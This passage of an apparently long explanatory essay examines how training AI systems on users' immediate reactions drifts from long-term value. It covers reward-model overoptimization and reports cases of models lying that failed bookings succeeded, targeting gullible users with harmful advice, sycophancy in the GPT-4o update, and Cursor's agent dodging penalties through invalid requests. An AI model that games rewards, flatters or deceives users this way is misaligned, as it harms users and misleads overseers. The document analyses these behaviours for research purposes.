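| 63 | −0.15% | +0.29% |
| 180 | −0.48% | −0.14% |

The daily effect becomes negative after about seven weeks, but the average stays positive for four months. If the slow loss were only 1.1%, the daily effect would stay positive for about 15 weeks. If it were below 1%, the gain would shrink but never reverse. Reversals therefore take longest to appear when the eventual harm is slight.

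### How reassuring the agreement is

In the Netflix comparison, the change in the table would count as agreement if the test was large enough, because the average effect is positive at both two weeks and two months. The permanent effect, however, is a loss of 0.5%. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, so the two estimates share some data and noise. Even a nine-week test, which is long for an A/B test, might have missed the reversal in Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, which showed a gain after one month and a loss after two years.

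Agreement on launch decisions is also a lenient standard. About 79% of the Netflix versions had no significant effect at two months, so a rule that always predicted no significant effect would have agreed with the two-month results that often. The reported figures also don't quite fit together. If 21% of the two-month results were significant but only 13.5% of the two-week estimates were, the two must disagree for at least 7.5% of versions, so agreement could be at most 92.5%.

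The study's results on effect sizes are more encouraging. The average difference between the two estimates was close to zero, so the early estimates weren't consistently too high or too low. But large differences were more common than a normal distribution would predict, so a company could still launch a version whose early estimate was far off.

Microsoft's standard requires both the early and the late result to be significant, which makes reversals hard to find. Suppose a change's true effect goes from two standard errors above zero to two below. Each result then has about a 52% chance of being significant in the right direction, so if their noise is independent, the company would detect the reversal only about 27% of the time. In a later Microsoft paper, *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn that short-term movements in a metric may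 not predict a change's long-term impact.

Teams' decisions to drop or launch a change also keep reversals from being observed. A team that sees activity fall after three weeks will usually drop the change, so nobody finds out whether activity would have recovered, as it did at YouTube. If activity rises, the team will usually launch the change for everyone, and nobody can measure a later decline unless the company keeps a group of users without it. Published work may instead make reversals look too common if companies mainly write about surprising cases. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time, so the view that reversals are rare rests largely on the experience of people who run these experiments.

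Their view that the short-term version of the outcome is hard to beat has a similar limit, because participants mostly judged that version by whether it led to the same decision. It also works less well for new products and radical changes. The evidence comes mainly from feeds, streaming services, search engines and marketplaces. Sigerson and colleagues say only that a similar problem may exist for chatbots.

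Ordinary product tests also don't show what happens when a company trains a model hard on the short-term metric. The Netflix study covers changes that people designed and considered worth testing, while a training algorithm makes changes without that screening. At Facebook, much of the extra activity in the first month came from letting clickbait and ad farms back into the feed, and a system trained only to increase that month's activity would be rewarded for doing the same.

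## Why training on a proxy increases its bias

Because training favours any behaviour that raises the proxy, a proxy that was accurate on past behaviour becomes less accurate as training continues.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. He wrote that any pattern seen in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to control the outcome (quoted in Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Goodhart's law is now better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

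### Selection favours errors

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 replies to a question and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. Each score is the reply's true quality X plus an error Z. Both are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the reward model is unbiased across all replies. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a reply with a given score, which in this case is:

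E[X | score] = score × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Choosing the reply with the highest score turns variance in the reward model's errors into bias. The highest of 16 scores averages 2.5, half from quality and half from error, so the model overrates the chosen reply by 1.25 on average. With 1,000 replies to choose from, it overrates the chosen reply by an average of 2.3.

Further training doesn't average these errors out, because a reward model gives the same reply the same score every time. More ratings do make the errors smaller.

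Selecting replies this way wastes effort but does no harm, since the chosen reply is still 1.25 better than average. Gao and colleagues point out that with errors like these, true quality would always rise with the score. In their experiments, true quality eventually fell, so something else must also go wrong.

### Behaviour that past data did not contain

One possible reason is that the proxy fails on replies that were too rare to matter before training. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible replies. Two each appear 49% of the time and have true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6, while the third appears 2% of the time and has a quality of 0.4. The reward is 60% quality and 40% an irrelevant score. If this score is 1 for the rare reply, which is flattering, and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the lowest-quality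 reply gets the highest reward.

In the original data, reward and quality have a correlation of 0.82. Training multiplies each reply's probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller λ favors high-reward replies more strongly. Average quality starts at 0.74 and rises to 0.82 at λ = 0.1, but falls to 0.47 at λ = 0.02 because the chatbot gives the flattering reply 86% of the time.

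A proxy can also fail because it never caused the result it predicted. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length. Training on that reward produces longer answers that are no more informative. The old data contained few long, empty answers because nobody had a reason to write them, so the reward model had little chance to learn that they are bad. The weekly notification that raises activity on day 7 is rewarded because of a similar gap in the old data.

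### When quality runs out before flattery

A simple model shows how a proxy can be useful at first and harmful later. Suppose training can make a chatbot both more useful and more flattering. Usefulness levels off because there are only so many mistakes to fix, but flattery can keep increasing. After training effort t:

proxy = 1 − exp(−t) + 0.2t

true value = 1 − exp(−t) − 0.2t

| Training effort | Proxy | True value | Bias |
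|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1.6 | 1.12 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| 3.0 | 1.55 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| 5.0 | 1.99 | −0.01 | 2.00 |

True value peaks near t = 1.6, where the gain in usefulness from further training equals the harm from the added flattery. By t = 5 the chatbot is no better than before training, although the proxy has risen throughout. The bias grows from the start, but a company that compared only early versions would see the proxy and the true value rise together.

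More ratings wouldn't change these curves, because the formulas contain no noise. More data reduces variance but not the bias that grows with optimization, so the best training signal depends on the amount of data and the amount of optimization. Suppose the company could train on a late outcome that doesn't reward flattery, but is so scarce and noisy that the chatbot learns at a quarter of the speed. The chatbot's true value would then be 1 − exp(−t/4). At t = 1 this is 0.22, half of what it achieves with the proxy. The two are equal at about t = 2.3, and at t = 5 the late outcome gives 0.71. If more late data doubled the speed of learning, the two would be equal at about t = 1.2.

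### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured curves of this shape at OpenAI. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of replies, optimized a language model against one of the small ones, and tracked both scores. They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which describes how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they started. With d as its square root, the gold score followed:

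- Picking the best of n replies: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. This formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

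*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports similar curves for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for reply length did not solve the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a similar pattern with rewards based on lists of criteria. On medical questions of a different kind from those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

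Some proxies don't help even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a reward for surface features of legal writing, such as citations and jargon, rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model, the improvement over the starting policy is at most about:

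σ√(2 × min(K, log(pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality across replies, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(pM), further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Picking the best of n replies gives a KL divergence of roughly log n − 1, so n can safely grow only in proportion to M.

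They tested the predicted effect of data using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose with √(log M), as predicted, though for the smallest reward model log M fitted about equally well. Returns diminish quickly under either fit. With p = 1, the formula allows only 40% more improvement for 500 times as much data.

In the experiments with gold models, the gold score is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup leaves out the gap between what people rate highly and what they actually want. More comparisons would make a reward model better at predicting which replies users like, including the flattering ones.

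### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a model can manipulate the feedback it is trained on. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on them, and collected new conversations.

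In the four settings, users discussed harmful habits with a therapy chatbot, tried to book something with a tool that always failed, asked whether to try something risky, or talked about politics. When all users were open to manipulation, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For instance, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and theft, and the booking assistant told users that failed bookings had succeeded. Those users couldn't see the error message, so they gave the assistant good ratings.

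The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could earn their approval. Notes on these users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when gameable users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Giving harmful replies to everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%, but a model that can recognize the gameable users can please both groups. Average results would hardly reveal this, because if the bad advice lowered retention by 10 percentage points among 2% of users, overall retention would fall by only 0.2 points.

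The model learned to distinguish gameable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to use this preference to tell them apart. In another version, the users' opening messages were identical, so the model had to distinguish them from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

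Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training data. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly but improved scores on public safety tests, which could give false reassurance. The second was to have another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the model trained on filtered data stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the filter often missed.

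The settings were partly unrealistic and there were no real users, so the study shows that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in a real product. When the researchers counted feedback over up to ten turns, training became unstable, and harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two turns.

### Later experiments

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters and a different training method. Half of the users were gameable. Larger models exploited these users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size) but more when giving advice (+0.81) or discussing politics (+0.72). Part of the difference came from the instructions, since telling the model in the advice setting that it was a therapist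 removed the link between size and harm. Larger models were also better at recognizing from writing style that a user wanted validation, and at exploiting that wish.

Safety training seems to have provided some protection. Two mid-sized models without it became about as exploitative in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models. The training method reinforces only replies that the model already produces, and safety training makes harmful ones rare. Models could also raise their reward without causing harm, for example by asking the user questions in the therapy and advice settings.

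In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found a similar pattern when they trained two models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. The largest relative increase, 189%, was in disinformation on social media, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained model's product descriptions 56% of the time, so at least some of the gain in appeal was real.

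All three studies used language models to play the users during training. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are unusually polite. When researchers asked them to be less polite, 11 out of 18 tasks moved to a different category of estimated difficulty. Simulations can show how training can go wrong, but the rates of harm measured in them may not carry over to real people.

### Limiting how far training goes

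The standard defence is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

training reward = proxy − β × KL divergence

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect as stopping early in their experiments. With or without a penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In the flattery example, at best, either method could hold training at t = 1.6, where the true value is 0.48.

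The penalty is also an average over conversations, so it only weakly discourages behaviour that targets a small group of users. Suppose training leaves replies to 98% of users unchanged but shifts replies to the other 2% by a divergence of 50. The average divergence is 1, less than the 1.8 that comes from picking the best of 16 replies.

The difficulty with early stopping is knowing when to stop, because the proxy is still rising when true value peaks. Williams and colleagues evaluated the version with the highest reward, since a company would normally choose that one. A company that needs six months to measure true value can't watch for the peak during training. It could release several versions with different amounts of training and compare them later, but the best amount might differ for the next model.

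### Adding better information

Fresh feedback can correct a reward model's errors on new behaviour. If a company splits the same total optimization into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the formula of Gao and colleagues predicts that the final gold score will rise by βd log k. The prediction assumes that the new ratings are sound. Williams and colleagues collected fresh feedback in every round, but harmful behaviour still emerged because users rewarded it.

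Using several rewards helps if their errors differ. A company can train an ensemble of reward models and use their average score, or the lowest one to be cautious. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such methods reduce over-optimization. But if each model's error has a shared part with variance c and an independent part with variance u, the average of k models has an error variance of c + u/k, which never falls below c. For example, ten models trained on the same thumbs-ups may all score flattery too highly. Rewards from different sources are less likely to share an error, although ChatGPT's training already combined several signals when the GPT-4o update went wrong.

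A few trusted judgments can also correct a proxy directly. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the proxy and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the proxy, and a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older version of the system. If the proxy gives a higher reward to the behaviour the person rejected, the correction mainly lowers that reward. Otherwise, it is meant to leave the reward unchanged. They then train a new policy on the corrected reward and repeat the process. In simulated tasks known for reward hacking, this method needed far fewer judgments than learning a reward from scratch.

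Starting from users' ratings reduces the number of expert judgments needed only if the correction is simpler than the full goal. Suppose a reward depends on 50 features of a reply, and the weights learned from users' ratings are right for every feature except flattery. Experts then need to estimate only one weight instead of 50. In a simple regression with uncorrelated features, that takes about a fiftieth as many judgments for the same total error. If the users' weights are all wrong in unrelated ways, the experts need as many judgments as they would without the ratings. The company must also know which weight is wrong, or at least that only a few are.

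*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) proves that under certain conditions, plentiful proxy data reduces the amount of expert data needed to learn the right policy. The result is meant for fields like medicine, education and law, where some expert judgments are often available. But the expert data has to cover the cases where the proxy fails. If 2% of users are open to manipulation, a random sample of 100 conversations would contain about two of theirs, and an expert would still have to recognize the harm before its consequences were known.

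## Language models trained on users' immediate reactions

Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have each reported training a language model on the immediate reactions of real users. All three got more of the reactions they trained for, along with behaviour they had not intended.

### Hearts on Meta's chatbot

Meta's researchers chose to train on heart reactions rather than on thumbs, whether people kept chatting, or whether they came back the next day. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages, but a product of Meta's size still collects enough of them to train on, and users almost always mean a heart as praise.

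Hearts were also associated with retention. Han and colleagues compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in their second week. Each increase of 10 percentage points in first-day hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying (the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving). The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

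These figures don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. The analysis adjusted for how many messages and image requests people sent on the first day, but not for how they already felt about chatbots. Someone who came looking for company may give hearts and return the next week whatever the model says. Even if the link were causal, the effect would be tiny. Meta's most successful version raised the heart rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. At 8% higher odds per 10 points, that would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02%. If half of all users normally stay, about 54 more per million would stay.

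The reward model was good at predicting which versions of the chatbot would earn more hearts. The researchers took ten versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, and averaged the model's scores for each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried the versions. Meta could therefore use the score to stop a release that would earn fewer hearts. But the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

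They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on three rewards. One reward model predicted which replies paid raters would find helpful, another penalized unsafe replies, and the third predicted hearts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the best, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts changed:

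| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from real users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts, so the baseline received roughly 1,000 hearts and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence intervals for the gain over the baseline are 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. The moderate version's gain might not be statistically significant in a stricter test.

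Han and colleagues describe the aggressive version's loss in helpfulness as 16%, but a percentage is hard to interpret on a scale with no natural zero. The difference between two scores is easier to interpret, because the helpfulness model was trained on choices between pairs of replies. The aggressive version's gap of 0.25 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 56% that the baseline's reply would be chosen over its own. For the moderate version, the probability is 52%.

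The use of "bye" increased because people often give a heart as they leave, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, and often wrote "Bye, sending love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Even the moderate version answered one greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline did.

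The goodbyes explain little of the gain, though. If the share of messages containing "bye" rises by about 2 percentage points and such messages earn twice the usual number of hearts, total hearts rise by about 2%, not 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Judging whether a warmer reply about someone's relationship was better is much harder than counting goodbyes and seeing that there are too many.

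Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores. They would also like to train on retention or trust, but they warn that retention can be much harder to model because it may have little to do with any particular reply. They report results for hearts but not whether the people who gave more of them stayed longer.

### A more cautious approach at Meta

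Another Meta team, which trained chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, decided not to use such signals as direct rewards. According to *CharacterFlywheel*, the team built models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. The team found that people saved thumbs ratings for final answers and goodbyes. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a model could predict reactions by recognizing the kind of conversation without learning which reply was better. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat.

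The first of these problems may also affect Meta's model for predicting which replies will receive a heart. Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, the model scores the first higher 85% of the time. But hearts are more common in certain kinds of conversation, so some of that accuracy may come from recognizing the topic. Training requires comparing several replies to the same message, which is harder.

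The character team took its main reward from paid annotators and used predicted user reactions only to help choose which replies to train on. It still over-optimized version 12, which the reward model scored above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations but in only 43.7% on internal ones. When real users tried version 12 for a week, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team has since aimed to keep a new version's win rate under the reward model below 65%, a form of early stopping.

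Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use in their one-week tests. But the aim was always engagement, so these results can't show whether people benefited from talking more to an artificial character.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users to the existing mix of rewards. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company believes that all these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

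OpenAI has not published its real reward weights, but invented numbers can show how changes that are harmless separately can do harm together. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while signals based on user approval give them 0.4 and 0.9. If one change moves 20% of the total weight to user approval, the frank reply still scores higher, by 0.64 to 0.50. If a second change moves another 20%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.58. The primary reward still ranks the two replies correctly, but the approval signals now outweigh it. Training then makes flattery increasingly common, because it favours the higher-scoring reply even when the difference is small.

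Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as maths and coding, safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users, and an A/B test with a small number of people. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. The people in the A/B test liked the new model, but that was weak evidence in its favour because OpenAI had just trained it on what people liked.

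*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version that did best in the A/B test was known inside the company as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

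This complicates OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Return visits are measured over days rather than seconds, so they are a slower signal than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but they also favoured the sycophantic model. They seem to have influenced which version OpenAI released rather than how it trained the model, because employees said the training error was giving too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Return visits during a test are still a fairly early signal, and users might have grown tired of the flattery after a few months.

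The staff who tried the model by hand did notice something, but the two accounts differ on how clear their warning was. According to OpenAI's review, some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off and several worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three employees told them that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI chose to go with good test results over a few people's impressions.

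The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained immediately, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

That version, from late March, was itself too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this problem, but the company didn't want to lose the March version's improvements in maths, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in April, as OpenAI's account implies, it can't explain the sycophancy in March. The reward probably made an existing tendency worse, so removing it would not have fully solved the problem.

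OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try certain models before release. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the A/B test results are good. This last change would have mattered most in April, because the company already had a warning and could have delayed the launch.

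### Cursor's online training

Cursor trains its Tab model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject as they work. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, used a separate small model to hide unpromising suggestions. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when not to make a suggestion.

This requires fresh data, because a policy-gradient update estimates how to improve the policy that produced the data, and each update replaces that policy. Cursor therefore releases the new version, collects reactions to it and updates again. Jackson and colleagues say this cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was that programmers had fewer bad suggestions to ignore.

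Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder to train this way because it carries out whole tasks. Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 that each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it on standard coding tests and releases it if it hasn't become noticeably worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

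Even with fresh data, the reward is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to make progress. In a hypothetical case where a new version raised the share of edits that users keep from 80% to 80.2%, measuring the difference with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 320,000 edits from each version. A company with less traffic would have to wait longer for each update or accept noisier updates.

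In A/B tests after this training, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the measures are close to those Cursor trained on. But whether an edit stays in the code is a stricter measure than an immediate thumbs-up, because the programmer has time to run the edit and change it.

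Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. The agent has to write a request in a set format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid requests. Composer learned to write invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it received no bad reward for a discarded example. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

Composer also learned to ask for clarification on risky tasks instead of making edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so making none avoided a penalty. Tab also avoids penalties by staying silent, but its users, unlike Composer's, haven't asked it to do anything. Composer would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

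This behaviour could have made the A/B metrics look better. Suppose a fifth of all edits are risky, and users keep 40% of those and 95% of the easy ones, which is 84% overall. An agent that stops attempting risky edits raises the figure to 95% while doing less of the work. Companies therefore need to track what a model attempts as well as how often it succeeds.

Neither Meta's nor Cursor's training signal measured whether a clarifying question had helped. The models that Meta's character team built to predict thumbs ratings scored these questions too low, while Cursor's reward favored them too much because asking one carried no risk.

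### What the user can check

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get something done, because each attempt "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument is good when applied to code that fails when somebody runs it, since a programmer who accepts a wrong edit may see an error message within minutes, complain to the agent and undo the change. The woman with the dog bowls had no similar way to test the chatbot's praise for her plan. She could have asked for the shipping costs, but the chatbot had given her no reason to.

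Kongsilp's experiments covered both situations. In an online shop, the simulated customer knew whether the agent had bought the right product. The agents started at about 13 points out of 100 and learned from the attempts that had earned clear approval. After two weeks, four of the five had reached 53 to 60, close to the 63 of agents trained on the true results. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single polite message in which the customer had given up.

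In the customer-service setting, customers thanked the agent for failures they couldn't see. When the larger of two models was trained on these thanks, the share of test tasks it completed fell from 23% to 4% in a month. Training on the true results also lowered its score, to 13%, so misplaced thanks weren't the only cause of the drop. The difference between the two kinds of training was clearer on airline tasks, where the model completed 35% after training on true results and 2% after training on thanks.

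Training on reactions from users who could see the result also had limits. The four successful shopping agents had dropped to between 9 and 22 points by day 60, although almost all the examples they learned from were real successes. Kongsilp doesn't know why, but the agents had only about two such examples a day.

Programmers may not notice a security flaw or a design that makes later changes difficult for months, and an edit can stay in the code because nobody has looked at it again. Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour of an edit. It expects agents to work alone for longer, so users will react less often but will judge a finished result. Each reaction should then be more informative, provided that the user examines the work and doesn't just read the agent's summary.

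### Learning from follow-up messages

A person who types "I said YES or NO only" has explained what was wrong, which a thumbs-down doesn't do. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a way to train on such messages without a reward model. In their example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet." When the user objects, the method shows the same model the objection and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original reply. The training signal for a token is:

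A = log [π(token | conversation, follow-up) / π(token | conversation)]

If the objection lowers the probability of a token from 0.6 to 0.15, A is log 0.25, or about −1.4, and training makes that token less likely in similar conversations. A is positive for tokens that the objection makes more likely. Training can therefore keep the word "YES" while making the rest of the sentence less likely. When the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model learns almost nothing.

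The researchers trained several models on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback. On AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge to compare a model's answers with a reference model's, the win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its scores for instruction following, creative writing, knowledge, and maths and coding also rose slightly. A 4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but the model got worse at hard maths and coding. Training the larger model on a random sample of conversations instead produced smaller gains on AlpacaEval and instruction following, and slightly lowered its maths and coding score.

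The method also adapts quickly to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to the new ones.

That speed helps with style but is risky when users want advice. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, the method increases a hidden reward that represents whatever the user wants. If the dog-bowl entrepreneur had written back "That's exactly what I needed to hear", the model would probably have rated its encouraging words as more likely after seeing that reply, and training would have reinforced them. The researchers warn that the method alone can't distinguish harmless feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. They suggest adding principles to the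 prompt on how to interpret feedback.

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains on complaints alone because they are more common than praise. In a collection of about 89,000 ChatGPT conversations, an automated classifier found dissatisfaction in 12% and satisfaction in 5%. The current model is given each complaint and writes a new reply. Training then makes the new reply more likely relative to the one the user disliked. The process repeats with the improved model.

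With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers may account for much of the apparent gain. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, the model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7.

A rival method that used replies users had liked as good examples did much worse, lowering the WildBench score to 37.9. The liked replies came from older ChatGPT models and may have been worse than what the new model could already write, so this result doesn't prove that complaints teach more than praise. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that simply imitating the replies in a subset of the same conversations halved a small model's win rate on AlpacaEval.

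Training on complaints doesn't reward flattery directly, but it can still teach a model to flatter. If a chatbot correctly tells someone that shipping will use up the profit on every bowl she sells, and she objects that it's being negative, *DRIFT* treats the chatbot's answer as the bad example. The new reply, which takes her objection into account, is likely to be more encouraging. Neither method checks whether the user was right, and the benchmarks measure the quality of answers rather than what happened to people who followed them.

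Complaints are most trustworthy when they are about something the user can judge immediately, such as format, tone, a missed instruction or code that doesn't run. A company could train on those complaints and leave out objections to facts or advice, but it would need a reliable way to tell the two kinds apart.

### How the laboratories use feedback since the GPT-4o episode

Later in 2025, OpenAI announced that it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measures long-term usefulness. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI still uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, perhaps with less weight. In August it released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, though some users found it cold.

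Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set several goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that return visits matter because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, but HH had also done well on that measure.

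In March 2026, Meta's character team still called the use of users' immediate reactions in reinforcement learning an open research question, while Cursor described updating Composer on them several times a day. These accounts cover 2025 and early 2026, so they don't establish which signals the companies' newest models learn from. They do show that companies can use the same reaction as a reward, as a filter for training examples, or as a test before release. A company that removes thumbs ratings from the reward can still use them in the other two ways, and if it keeps releasing whichever version people like best, it is still selecting for approval.

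## Predicted long-term value as the reward

A company can predict a long-term outcome from what users have done so far, train on that prediction, and revise it as more of the outcome becomes known. This avoids both training on today's thumbs-up and waiting six months for a better signal. The prediction works like a surrogate index, but it supplies the reward for millions of separate choices, while a surrogate index estimates the effect of one finished change. Systems of this kind already choose podcasts, newspaper discounts and images.

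### Splitting the prediction in two

Suppose an online bookshop wants to recommend e-books that customers will finish within 90 days. If it learns only from the final result, it has to recommend every new title for 90 days before it learns anything. Mann, Gowal and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems*, use an intermediate observation, such as how far the customer has read after one day, to split the prediction into two parts:

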